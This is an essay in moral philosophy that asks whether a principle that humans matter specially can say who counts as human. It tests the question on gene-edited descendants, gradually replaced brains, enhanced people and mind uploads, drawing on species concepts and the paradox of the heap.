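# Can a human-centred axiom tell humans from non-humans? Uploaded minds, simulated people, augmented humans and artificial successors

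## What a human-centred axiom says, and what it would take for it to be coherent

A human-centred axiom is a moral principle that humans matter specially, or that the future has to remain human, and its holders do not derive it from anything deeper. Many people hold such a principle without stating it. Everyone alive today has human parents, a human body and a human sort of mind, so it has rarely mattered which of these the principle was about. Several technologies, most of them still hypothetical, would separate these three features: computer copies of brains, people who live only inside simulations, radically altered bodies and genes, and minds that engineers make from scratch. The question is then whether we can still use the word "human" to say whom the axiom protects and, if so, whether the axiom is worth keeping.

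The neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel openly stated such an axiom in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2022). He broadly agrees with longtermists, who give moral weight to the lives of future generations, but complains that they worry about growth and extinction and forget to ask whether humanity will stay human. He considers keeping humanity human an "axiomatic moral principle in its own right", which no other longtermist aim can replace.

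Hoel's first reason is that the further a civilisation departs from people as they are now, the less sense it makes to apply our ethics to it. He argues that murder would amount to nothing for a mind the size of a planet, or for a digital consciousness able to copy itself without limit. His second reason is that humanness has moral worth of its own, above happiness. The drugged citizens of *Brave New World* are happy, but the novel is still a dystopia because they have lost human relationships and human ways of living. The plaster bodies at Pompeii, some of them holding hands, move us because we recognise the lives those people had.

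These reasons are hard to reconcile. If nobody can pass moral judgement on an inhuman society, then nobody can call it bad, yet Hoel calls several of them horrors. The most likely fix is to read "horror" as a judgement on the loss of humanness, which we can make now, rather than on whatever comes afterwards. Hoel's position then depends almost entirely on the worth of humanness. This reading also fits the word "axiomatic" better, since a principle justified by the limits of our judgement is not a starting assumption.

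Hoel then considers four futures, each named after a thinker, and rejects three. In the Nietzschean future, parents edit their children's genes. His argument uses an inequality from evolutionary biology, in which a gene for altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the benefit to those the carrier helps, *r* is their relatedness to the carrier, and *c* is the cost to the carrier. Some biologists add a term for the benefit to the wider group, *Be*, which makes the condition *rb* + *Be* > *c*. Hoel thinks parents who design one child at a time would ignore this group benefit, because none of them wants their own child to make the sacrifice. He expects them to repeatedly choose intelligence over empathy, eventually producing beautiful, clever people who despise everyone else.

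In the future Hoel names after Alan Turing, machines that behave intelligently but feel nothing spread into every part of life. He models them on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rulebooks so well that his written replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. Hoel cites a 2020 survey in which fewer than 18% of philosophers thought the room understood Chinese. He adds that on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness he worked on as a graduate student, a computer emulating a brain might have no experience at all. We would owe such an emulation nothing, and he calls such unconscious machines abominations. The survey supports his case less than he suggests, because a philosopher can deny that the room understands Chinese and still expect a faithful copy of a brain to be conscious. Hoel claims only that artificial minds can be unconscious,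 and perhaps will be.

The remaining nightmare, a single mind made of many linked people, comes from the Jesuit and scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. After surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of the brain, patients sometimes behave as if they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that a strong enough link between two brains would merge their two streams into one. Individual neurons have no consciousness of their own, and he fears that the members of a group mind would end up with none either.

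Hoel sides with the future he names after Shakespeare, in which people may settle the galaxy and even stop dying, but racism and war continue. He concedes that what counts as human is "awfully subjective" and offers the Shakespeare Test as a slight improvement. A future civilisation passes if it still reflects something of Shakespeare's work and can still appreciate him. Because the test applies to civilisations, it cannot by itself settle whether a particular being is human. Hoel also rejects the other three futures for different reasons: the edited children lack fellow feeling, the machines lack consciousness, and the merged minds lack separate selves. A computer copy of somebody's brain that was conscious, kind, separate from other minds and moved by *King Lear* would have none of these defects, and Hoel's essay does not address whether it would count as human.

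Fifty years earlier, the philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a similar principle in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He argued that all earlier ethics had assumed that there would be people and that the human condition was fixed, but that technology had made both matters of choice. He therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of our actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also gave other wordings, which are not equivalent. Under one, we must not compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite continuation on earth, and a population of contented, electrically pacified people might meet that requirement. Under another, we must will "the future wholeness of Man", which those people would presumably lack.

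Jonas expected people to readily accept his principle as a "general axiom", as persuasive and as impossible to prove as the thought that a world is better than no world. Under Immanuel Kant's test, a moral rule must be one that everyone could follow without contradiction. Jonas saw that this test could not support his principle, because there is no contradiction in the idea that humanity ends, or in accepting the non-existence of later generations in exchange for present happiness. He did not base the principle on welfare either, since he thought humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness and immorality always outweighed morality. He said its ultimate ground could only be metaphysical. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, quotes a further concession from Jonas's 1979 book that a duty to people who do not yet exist is hard to justify in theory,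 and perhaps impossible to justify without religion.

Everything then depends on what "genuine" means. In the address, Jonas worried about life extension, control of behaviour through drugs and electrodes, and the redesign of our genes. He said that judging them would involve the image of man we entertain, but he did not supply that image. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, quotes a later passage in which Jonas seems to decide against supplying one. There, Jonas cares most about keeping open the "horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species, rather than perpetuating any particular picture of human life. On that reading, Jonas relies on the biological species and leaves its way of life open. Hoel instead specifies a way of life, with Shakespeare as its measure, and accepts a good deal of change in the body.

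### Three forms of the axiom

People who call their ethics human-centred may have any of three principles in mind, and each makes its own demands on the word "human".

The *priority form* is the claim that humans matter more than other beings. It concerns moral status, which a being has when it matters morally for its own sake. For example, someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, while someone who kicks a car wrongs at most its owner. Someone who accepts the priority form may think that dogs have some moral status but less than humans, or that only humans have any. Part of its appeal is that people recoil from the alternative. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* describes how utilitarian impartiality, which gives no extra weight to one's own children or one's own kind, strikes many people as cold and inhuman. Opponents of the priority form call it speciesist, arguing that favouring one's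 own species is a prejudice like racism. Whoever is right, applying the priority form requires classifying each individual as human or non-human, because that determines whose interests come first when they conflict.

On the *continuity form*, which both Hoel and Jonas hold, the future must stay human. This may mean that there must always be humans, or that the civilisation of the future must be a human one. If ten million people lived contentedly in one valley of a planet that machines otherwise owned and ran, that world would meet the first requirement but not the second. The continuity form is independent of the priority form. Someone can want humanity to continue, as others want a language to survive, without ranking humans above anyone else. Someone can also think that humans matter most for as long as there are any, but see no duty to keep producing them.

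The *protection form* is that a machine must protect humans, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics. This is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but it can still go wrong in hard cases. A machine that controls the power to a computer running somebody's emulated brain cannot suspend judgement as a philosopher can, because it will either keep the power on or cut it.

### How an axiom without a proof can fail

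The lack of a proof is no objection to any of these, because justification has to stop somewhere. A utilitarian who starts from the badness of suffering has not proved that either. Someone who wants *humans* to continue, and would not accept an equally happy and equally moral substitute, even has a reason to prefer an axiom to an argument, since two arguments for preventing extinction seem to support less than that. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* reports that some philosophers explain the importance of preventing extinction by the number of flourishing lives the future could hold, but those lives need not be human. Tiarsmith's *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (2013) finds Jonas's own argument untenable and defends the duty to keep humanity going on the grounds that whoever accepts a binding moral principle must also accept a duty to preserve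 its preconditions, which include humanity's existence. But a moral principle needs somebody able to follow it, and that somebody need not be human either.

Stopping there does not make the axiom trustworthy. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick set four conditions for trusting a principle that seems self-evident. Its terms must be clear and precise. It must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, because people easily mistake strong feelings for insight, and even rules of etiquette that rest only on custom can feel obvious. It must not contradict other principles that seem equally evident. And it must not be denied by others who are no more likely to be mistaken than oneself.

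A human-centred axiom plainly fails the condition about disagreement, but so do most interesting moral principles. The demand for clear terms is more useful here. Sidgwick found that nearly everyone accepted the maxims of common-sense morality while they were vague, but that this agreement broke down once he tried to make them definite. "Humanity must remain human" seems to be such a maxim. Hoel is probably right that the average person on the street would agree to it, but the agreement would probably not last through a conversation about brain scans. Sidgwick also warned against circular doctrines. Jonas's "mankind worthy of the human name" comes close to being one if we can only find out who is worthy of the name by asking whom the axiom ought to cover.

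So the thing to examine is the definition of "human" that a holder of the axiom puts into it. Four tests apply to any such definition:

- *Consistency.* Nobody who applies the definition correctly can reach both verdicts, human and not human, on the same being.
- *Decisiveness.* It yields an answer in the cases where something important turns on the answer. It need not settle cases that will never come up.
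- *Membership.* It covers the people who assert the axiom, and those they obviously mean to include. A definition by forty-six chromosomes fails, because most people with Down syndrome have forty-seven.
- *Concern.* It tracks what those people care about. A definition by living cells with human DNA covers everyone who asserts the axiom, but it also covers a cell culture in a laboratory dish, and nobody was trying to save that.

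Consistency is the easiest of these to achieve, since anyone can stipulate a definition and stick to it, but it is hard to pass all four at once.

Critics of the axiom tend to confuse three faults in a definition: inconsistency, vagueness and arbitrariness. A library's rules are inconsistent if they count everyone who lives in the town as a local and everyone who works outside it as a visitor, because someone who lives in the town and works elsewhere is then both. Definitions of "human" usually go wrong in the same way. Somebody uses two criteria, such as ancestry and a certain kind of mind, that give the same answer for everyone they have met, and then meets a case where the answers differ. Choosing one criterion or ranking the two fixes this, but it means giving up an answer that one of them had made seem obvious.

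The word "evening" is vague. It has no exact starting minute, and half past five in April is a borderline case, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Yet noon is certainly not evening, and people who agree to meet in the evening do meet. Using a vague word doesn't force anyone to contradict themselves. Vagueness is a problem only when important decisions depend on borderline cases, because the word can't settle them.

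A voting age of eighteen is consistent and precise, but it is arbitrary at the edge, because a person's judgement doesn't suddenly change on their eighteenth birthday. Most people accept this because age is related to what they want in a voter and the line has to go somewhere. A minimum height for voters would be completely arbitrary and would fail the test of concern. The usual way to remove vagueness is to draw a sharp line, which introduces at least the milder kind of arbitrariness. A defender of the axiom can accept some arbitrariness, but the charge is much harder to dismiss when a life depends on which side of the line someone falls.

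### Seven test beings

Every serious definition of "human" covers nearly all ordinary people, so we need unusual cases to compare definitions. The beings below have some, but not all, of the features that occur together in everyone alive now. The first two are augmented humans, people who were born biologically and whose bodies, brains or genes have been changed or partly replaced by technology. In several of the others, the mind's substrate (the material it runs on) is silicon instead of neurons.

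- *The gene-edited descendant* comes from an unbroken line of human parents, but generations of editing have left her unable to have children with anyone like us.
- *The person with a replaced brain* has had surgeons swap his neurons for electronic parts, a few at a time over many years, while he went on working and talking to his family.
- *The upload* is a running computer emulation of one particular person's brain, which technicians made from a scan of it; the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger have asked whether the survival of such emulations would count as humanity's survival.
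- *The blended emulation* is a single working mind that engineers assembled from scans of many brains, so that it remembers pieces of many lives and continues none of them in particular.
- *The simulated human* is a human-like person who has only ever existed inside a computer simulation and whom nobody copied from anyone.
- *The AI trained on human writing* is a human-made intelligence, an artificial mind or system that people designed or trained and did not copy from a human brain, and nearly everything it has learned comes from what humans wrote.
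- *The unfeeling system* is another human-made intelligence, as capable as you like, with no experience of any kind.

Some of these cases differ from each other in only one respect. The man with the replaced brain and the upload might end up with the same memories running on the same sort of hardware, one gradually and the other in an afternoon. The upload and the simulated human might be unable to tell by introspection which of them once had a body. The AI trained on human writing might produce the same sentences as the unfeeling system and differ from it, if at all, only in being conscious. Anyone who calls one member of such a pair human and the other not has to say which difference they are relying on and why it should matter so much.

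## Human as a biological kind: evolved, edited and augmented people

The obvious definition of a human is the biological one, a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. A human-centred axiom that used it could rely on biology to sort humans from non-humans, but biologists don't agree on what a species is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts over twenty definitions, and Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, cites a later count of 28. Nearly all of them give the same answer for people alive today, but they give different answers for people whose genes somebody has redesigned and for people somebody has built.

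### Four accounts of a species

The best-known account defines a species as a group of populations whose members can have fertile young with each other but not with members of other such groups. It explains how new species arise when a sea or a mountain range divides a population and the two halves drift apart genetically until they can no longer breed together. The account applies to populations, so a woman who cannot have children still belongs to the species. The gene-edited descendant differs because nobody in her community can have children with people like us. If that community lived alongside unedited people, the two would be separate species.

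The descendant is harder to classify if no unedited people are left. Suppose that each generation could have had children with the one before it, but the last could not have had them with the first. Ring species are a similar case, spread over space instead of time. Neighbouring populations around a mountain range or an ocean can interbreed, but populations far apart on the ring cannot. Biologists usually treat the ring as one species, which suggests that the descendant still belongs to ours, although comparing her directly with us suggests that she doesn't. The interbreeding account also doesn't cover organisms that reproduce without sex, so it wouldn't apply to our descendants if they reproduced by cloning.

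A second account defines a species by shared ancestry, as a particular stretch of a branch on the tree of life. In the strict version that Brigandt describes, change along an unsplit branch never produces a new species, no matter how great the change is. When a branch splits, the old species ceases to exist and two new ones begin. On this version, the descendant is human only if the human branch has not split, even though she descends from humans through an unbroken line of parents.

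Both halves of this rule are awkward for someone who wants the future to stay human. If everyone edits their children's genes and humanity remains one population, the result is still *Homo sapiens*, however much bodies and minds change. But if only half of humanity does it and the two halves stop interbreeding, *Homo sapiens* is extinct, and even the people who changed nothing belong to a new species. Not every ancestry-based account includes the extinction rule, but Brigandt points out that on several accounts an animal's species depends on events elsewhere, such as whether another population branched off. People who care about staying human don't think their own humanity depends on what strangers on another continent do to their embryos.

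In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull proposed that a species is a single thing spread out over space and time, rather than a kind. Gold is a kind because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it is and whatever its history. Hull's *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) describes a species as a historical entity, to which organisms belong as cells belong to a body. A species begins once, in one place, and cannot come back after it goes extinct.

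Hull argues that each species is a single continuous thing because species evolve by natural selection. Selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring, so the generations must be physically connected. On this view, resemblance doesn't settle whether an organism belongs to a species, just as a boy's best friend may look exactly like him without being his brother.

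If a species is an individual, a gene-edited descendant can still count as human, because an individual can change enormously and remain the same individual, as a baby does in becoming an old man. But this leaves no obvious point at which she would stop counting as human. Brigandt objects that defenders of the view have stressed how much a species can change without explaining what keeps it the same individual across evolutionary time. Without that explanation, the view cannot be used to identify the last human.

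The philosopher Richard Boyd returned to resemblance, treating a species as a cluster of traits that its members tend to share and the mechanisms that keep those traits together, such as interbreeding, common patterns of growth and similar environmental pressures. No single trait is required. A dog with three legs is still a dog, though we can reasonably expect a dog to have four. Whether the edited descendant is human then depends on how much of the cluster she retains and on what produces it. If her parents chose her traits from a catalogue, one of the old mechanisms has largely gone.

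Boyd's account comes closest to what people like Hoel want to preserve, because it treats similarity to us as relevant to whether something is human. It has well-known problems as biology. The account is meant to explain similarity, but members of one species can be extremely different, as caterpillars and butterflies are. Boyd also puts resemblance first when it conflicts with ancestry, while most systematists, the biologists who classify organisms, think ancestry should take priority.

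### A copy with no parents

If a machine assembled a woman from atoms to match an ordinary woman exactly, she would sit up and ask where she was, but she would have no parents.

On the interbreeding account she is human, or at least nothing about her body rules it out, because she could have children with an ordinary man. Boyd's account also favours counting her as human, because she has every trait in the cluster and her missing family history is only one mechanism among several. If ancestry defines the species, she is not human, since she has no ancestors. Ghiselin and Hull's view leads to the same conclusion. The essay *What is an individual* makes the point with creatures on a distant planet who are biologically identical to us but are not *Homo sapiens*.

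According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, Hull allowed an exception for a being synthesised by scientists. He suggested that it might belong to the species if it had offspring with humans born in the usual way, because it would then have joined the network of reproduction that holds the species together. This makes good sense for tracing the flow of genes, but it is a bizarre guide to whom an axiom should protect. If scientists made two identical women, and only one chose to have a child, she would become human and the other would not.

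Efforts to bring back extinct animals raise the same question in practice. If scientists used DNA from the permafrost to produce an animal exactly like a woolly mammoth, the species would have returned if resemblance is what matters. If a species has to be a continuous lineage, the answer depends on whether the laboratory technique counts as a form of reproduction, and Brigandt reports that philosophers still disagree about this. The same argument might support counting the woman as human. If the machine worked from a scan of somebody, that person is arguably an unusual sort of parent, though she would have no parent if her atoms had fallen into place by chance.

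Her case counts heavily against defining "human" by ancestry alone in a human-centred axiom. Anyone who met her would find that she felt pain, worried about the future and laughed at the right moments, yet under such a definition killing her would not be killing a human. The definition can still be consistent, and it covers everyone who now asserts the axiom. Her case is the easiest example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that the concept of a species does not track value.

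A defender of the axiom could instead pick the interbreeding account or Boyd's. Biologists themselves choose between species concepts to suit their purposes. On one concept the Alabama sturgeon is a critically endangered species, and on another it is only part of a species that is doing fine, so a conservationist has a reason to prefer the first. A moralist can choose in the same way, but would then be deciding who is human by a view of what matters rather than by biology.

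### Why there is no human essence, and what is left of human nature

Perhaps some feature more basic than breeding or ancestry makes someone human, as having 79 protons makes an atom gold. Philosophers call such a feature an essence. All humans would have to have it, and nothing else could.

Few biologists think humans have a biological essence, meaning a trait present in every human who will ever live and absent from every other organism in the history of life. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes can remove any trait from some member of a species, and one exception is enough to show that the trait was not essential. Other species may also share the trait, since related species inherit the same genes and unrelated species often evolve similar traits independently, as pandas and primates did with opposable thumbs. New species also usually form slowly, so there is no first generation that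 suddenly has the essence.

Humans need not share any stretch of DNA that makes them human, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on human nature. Different networks of genes can produce the same trait in different people, and even a gene that everyone had would be universal only by luck. Language doesn't define humans either. Some humans never acquire the ability to arrange words into a sensible answer to anything, and machines now have it, though in 1637 René Descartes thought it set humans apart from both animals and machines.

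The philosopher Michael Devitt disputes the view that ancestry alone defines a species. He argues that ancestry cannot explain why zebras have stripes, and that something inside zebras must be part of what makes them zebras. His critics reply that the mechanism in the embryo that produces stripes also exists in cats, and that some zebras lack it. The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts that descent is a kind of essence but concedes that it doesn't explain what the members of a species are typically like. Descent can sort organisms into species, but someone who holds the axiom could not use it to learn what is special about humans.

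Hull argued in 1986 that human nature has no place in biology, because no trait is both universal among humans and confined to them, except perhaps briefly and by accident. He didn't think a looser definition by overlapping traits would help, because statistics alone can divide organisms into groups in endless ways. He also asked why all humans should need to be essentially the same to have human rights. Ghiselin also rejected human nature, calling it a superstition.

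Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, agrees with Hull about essences but still defends the idea of human nature, which he defines as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. These include walking on two legs and being frightened by sudden noises. The belief that water is wet is not included, because people everywhere learn it and it has no evolutionary history of its own. A description of human nature is then rather like an entry in a field guide to birds. It lists typical properties, which are not conditions of membership, so someone who cannot walk or speak is no less human.

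Machery's account of human nature cannot meet the needs of a human-centred axiom. He accepts that human nature may change, that other animals share much of it and that there is nothing wrong with lacking it. The edited descendant could have lost most of it and still be human. Anyone who wants to turn his description into a demand that humans keep these properties has to add a judgement about which ones are worth keeping, since they probably include fear of strangers.

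Later writers have tried to make the idea of human nature more useful. Lewens (2024), in *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters and Marco J Nathan's The Quest*, objects that field guides list traits that are easy to see and peculiar to one species. Our ability to learn from each other is neither easy to see nor peculiar to us, yet it plainly matters more than most traits a field guide would list. He reviews Mameli's proposal that human nature consists of whichever human traits and differences are important for our projects, and Nathan's argument that we cannot even debate enhancement without some notion of human nature. Lewens is unconvinced by Nathan's argument, because we can ask whether it would be wise to alter people's empathy, attention span or eyesight, and in whom, without asking whether to alter human nature. These narrower questions are also easier to answer.

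That is a serious suggestion for an axiom like Hoel's. He worried that designer children would lack fellow feeling, and one can oppose that without deciding what species they belong to. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, whose work Brigandt discusses, argues that no single thing settles who is human, describes what humans are like, and explains why they are like that, although people expect human nature to do all three. "Keep humanity human" sounds like one demand largely because the same people have so far met all the demands it combines.

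### Replacing a brain in a thousand operations

Editing changes people before they are born, while augmentation raises the possibility that someone might start out human and later stop being human. Current technology is far too limited for that. Most brain implants carry signals into or out of the brain or adjust its activity, leaving its neurons in place. The most common are cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerves of deaf people. Surgeons had fitted about a million of them by 2022. By 2019, more than 160,000 patients had received deep brain stimulators, which use electrical pulses to calm the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Implants that read signals from the brain remain experimental. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. Its device has 1,024 electrodes and lets paralysed people move a cursor by intending to. In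 results published in 2024, a team at the University of California, Davis, reported placing 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease. A computer turned his attempts to talk into words with up to 97.5 per cent accuracy. Levin, in *The Space Of Possible Minds*, already counts people with cochlear implants as hybrids of biology and technology, but nobody doubts that they are human.

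The case of the man with a replaced brain extends this a very long way. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Suppose that surgeons exchange them for electronic parts that do the same work, in 1,000 equal steps, so that each operation replaces 86 million neurons, or a tenth of one per cent. At one operation a week the job takes about nineteen years. The argument that he remains human throughout has two premises:

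1. Before the first operation, he is human.
2. If he is human before an operation, he is human after it.
3. Therefore he is human after the thousandth operation, when he has no neurons left.

Almost everyone grants the first premise. The second is attractive because each operation is so small. A severe stroke can destroy more than a billion neurons, over a dozen times as many as one operation replaces, and the patient is still human even though nothing takes their place. It would be very strange if replacing 86 million neurons with working substitutes made someone non-human.

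Let *H*(*n*) mean "he is human after *n* operations". The first premise is *H*(0), and the second is that *H*(*n*) implies *H*(*n* + 1) for every *n* from 0 to 999. Applying the second premise once gives *H*(1), when he has 85.914 billion neurons left. Applying it 500 times gives *H*(500), when he has 43 billion left. Applying it 1,000 times gives *H*(1000), so he is human even with no neurons left.

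The argument also works in reverse. Someone who thinks that a man with a wholly electronic brain is not human holds that *H*(1000) is false. If surgeons put the neurons back, 86 million at a time, it would be just as strange for so small a change to turn a non-human into a human. So he is not human at step 999, or at step 998, and after 1,000 applications of this reasoning *H*(0) is false too, which means he wasn't human before the surgery. Since nothing distinguishes him from the rest of us at that point, we aren't human either.

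The two arguments are equally good because they share a premise. "If he is human before, he is human after" means the same as "if he is not human after, he was not human before." On its own, this premise shows only that both ends of the series must get the same verdict. Anyone who uses the forward version to prove that an electronic brain makes no difference has simply assumed that the person at the start is human, rather than that the one at the end is not.

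This is the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into a non-heap, and so a single grain is a heap. It is a problem for definitions of "human" that require a human brain or enough human tissue. If being human is instead a matter of ancestry, both premises are true and so is the conclusion, because surgery cannot change who somebody's parents were. The ancestry definition would be in doubt only if the surgeons went on to replace the rest of his body. We would then have to ask whether something without a living cell can belong to a biological species. Animalists, who hold that each of us is an organism, would ask whether he had survived at all.

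### Where the line could be

Anyone who thinks the person is clearly human at the start and clearly not human at the end must reject the second premise for at least one operation. Philosophers disagree about what rejecting it involves.

The boldest reply is that a sharp boundary exists but we cannot find it. Perhaps the man is human after operation 612 and not after operation 613. Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this view, holds that people's use of a word fixes its exact boundary in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Someone who correctly guessed 612 still would not know it, because if people had used the word slightly differently, the boundary would have moved and the same guess would have been wrong. This view preserves ordinary logic. But it is hard to believe that our careless use of the word "human", which nobody has ever applied to such a man, picks out one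 operation from a thousand. The view also creates a worse problem for an axiom, because a man's standing would depend on a fact that nobody could ever discover.

Another reply makes humanity a matter of degree. On this view, "he is human" could start with a truth value of 1 and lose 0.001 with each operation, reaching 0 at the end. In the standard version of this logic, "if *A*, then *B*" has a value of 1 minus any drop in value from *A* to *B*, so every instance of the second premise has a value of 0.999. The premise is tempting because each instance is almost completely true, but the argument fails because a thousand shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1.

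This arithmetic counts all neurons equally. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly fine-tunes movement. If the surgeons began there, the man would count as only one-fifth human after some 800 operations, before they had reached anything that most people associate with personality. If they began with the cortex, he would still count as about four-fifths human when they had finished with it. Choosing a scale for degrees of humanity therefore means deciding what matters about being human, which was the original question. Even with an agreed scale, the number would be hard to use. An axiom's holder might give a half-human's interests half the extra weight, but it's hard to see how a rule against killing humans could half apply.

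A third group of philosophers says that ordinary usage leaves the middle of the series undecided. We could draw the line at operation 400 or 600 without misusing the word "human", but not at operation 2. They count a statement as true if it holds wherever we draw a permissible line. On this view "there is a last operation after which he is human" is true, since every line creates one, though no particular operation can truly be called the last. The view explains why drawing a line is legitimate, although its reasoning sounds like a trick. Someone who draws a line in the middle neither reports nor contradicts a fact about those cases.

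The law could stipulate that anyone with at least half of their original neurons is human, in which case the man would stop counting as human at operation 501. One reason to be wary of this is Hauskeller's argument, in *Making Sense of What We Are*, that "human" is less a label for a type of thing than a name that confers dignity, so definitions of it are attempts to persuade. Stipulating that a man is no longer human would then take dignity from him, whereas stipulating the length of a metre harms nobody.

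### Incoherent or only costly?

None of this makes a human-centred axiom incoherent. Its holder faces a contradiction only if they claim that the man is human at the beginning, that he is not human at the end, and that no single operation can make the difference. The first two claims are consistent without the third. There is also good reason to reject the third in general, because by the same principle nobody would ever be bald, old or tall.

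The vagueness of "human" does more harm, though, the more moral weight the word carries. If humans count for only slightly more than other beings, a misplaced line does little damage. But if the smallest human interest outweighs every non-human one, a single operation on a tenth of one per cent of his brain moves the man from the top of the moral order to the bottom. Someone who holds this absolute priority can't appeal to degrees, because the priority has no intermediate levels. They have to accept a sudden drop somewhere in the series, and because each step is so small, the drop looks indefensible wherever they put it.

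Legal ages, such as the voting age, are a precedent for drawing a line somewhere, but the reasons they are acceptable do not carry over. A seventeen-year-old who is unfairly excluded only has to wait, whereas the man who has passed operation 501 will remain excluded however long he waits. The law also sets different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol, so young people gain rights gradually.

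The definition of death is a closer comparison. Dying is a process, and ventilators can keep a heart beating after the brain has stopped working, so American states legally count the irreversible loss of all brain function as death. In December 2013 doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead under this definition. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject that standard on religious grounds. She was legally alive there until 2018, though still legally dead in California. Her case was terrible for everyone involved, but it didn't show that the difference between life and death is an illusion or that laws against killing are incoherent. Almost all deaths are clear, and people drew a legal line for the others after arguing about what purposes it should serve.

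Someone who holds the axiom could likewise draw the line where mistakes do the least harm. For the protection form, which gives a machine a duty to protect humans, this favours a generous definition of "human". Wrongly treating the man with the replaced brain as non-human might kill him, whereas the opposite mistake wastes some effort. For the continuity form, which requires the future to stay human, a generous definition is dangerous because, if it is lenient enough, a world with nothing left of what Hoel or Jonas loved would still count as a success. Someone who holds both forms may therefore need two definitions, since the same one can't be the cautious choice for both.

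### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The man in the thousand operations gains no new abilities, because his new parts do what the old ones did. But most people who want to augment themselves want to be better at something, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that getting much better could end a person's humanity.

Agar accepts some forms of enhancement. As Bronstein recalls in *Book review* (2010), Agar argued in 2004 that parents should be free to enhance their future children, provided this enriched the children's choices in life. *Humanity's End* (Agar, 2010) argues against radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond anything now possible for humans, giving them minds cleverer than the greatest geniuses and lives thousands of years long. Agar responds to, among others, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to free us from our biology, and the anti-ageing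 campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who wants therapies to add more than a year of life for each year that passes.

Agar's argument rests on the claim that the value of certain experiences is relative to the species of the one who has them. Human friendships, human games and raising human children are worth a great deal to beings with roughly our minds and lifespans. A woman who thought a thousand times faster than her husband might find his conversation too simple to interest her. She would have lost something that used to matter to her, and she would no longer be able to miss it. Agar thinks that beings so far beyond human limits are no longer properly human, and that we have a strong reason not to become them, even if they would be delighted with the result.

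One can accept much of this and still think the woman is human. None of the four accounts of a species sets a limit on intelligence or lifespan. She has human parents, and unless her enhancements prevent it, she can have children with ordinary men. Only Boyd's cluster account gives Agar's view some support, and even there one extraordinary trait would not outweigh all the others. He seems to need a definition based on a way of life, and he would then have to explain why that way of life includes these experiences and not others. If he answers that these are the valuable ones, calling them "human" adds nothing to his argument.

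It is also unclear why a reason to value human experiences is a reason to go on being human. Having a certain nature now does not oblige someone to keep it. Levin points to puberty, which remodels the brain and rearranges a person's priorities, and asks whether the earlier person still exists. A ten-year-old might well be appalled by an accurate account of what would interest him at twenty, but we don't think this gives him a strong reason to stay ten.

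Agar fairly answers that growing up is part of a human life, and that everyone around the boy has been through it or soon will. Nobody has been through radical enhancement and can confirm that the exchange was a good one. This is a good reason to go slowly, in steps small enough to regret and reverse. It is a weaker argument against ever becoming radically enhanced, since a long series of small steps, each welcome to the person who takes it, could have the same result.

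Agar's concern is independent of whether a person's brain is made of neurons. The man with the electronic brain still loves his wife, loses at chess and dreads the dentist, so by Agar's standard he has kept nearly everything worth keeping. The woman who outgrew her husband has suffered the kind of loss Agar worries about, though she might have changed through edited genes and living cells alone.

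## Uploaded minds: the same person, a human, or neither

The man with the replaced brain kept his body and his life at home, but an upload would leave both behind in an afternoon. Some people who hope to escape old age by uploading expect to fall asleep in a clinic and wake up inside a computer. They may not be the ones who wake up, and even if they are, they may no longer be human.

### How uploading would work

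In the usual proposals for uploading a mind, technicians scan a brain to find out how its parts connect and how each part behaves, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model with either a robot body or a virtual one. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes three main routes to uploading.

On the destructive route, technicians freeze the brain and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer. The non-destructive route would need imaging fine enough to pick out single synapses, the junctions between neurons, inside a living head. Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, and today's non-invasive scanners cannot even show individual neurons. On the gradual route, a tiny device attaches itself to each neuron, learns its function and then takes over from it, perhaps by sending radio signals to a computer. This continues until the devices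 have taken over all the brain's functions.

Engineers could also imitate somebody without a scan, by training a language model on her diary. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call this a simulation, because it reproduces her writing but not the brain processes that led to it. An emulation has to reproduce those processes, at some chosen level of detail. If someone asked about a childhood holiday that the diary left out, the simulation would probably make something up, while the emulation would either remember it or say that it didn't.

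### How far emulation has got

Mapping a whole brain's synapses still means destroying the brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest complete map so far, published in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

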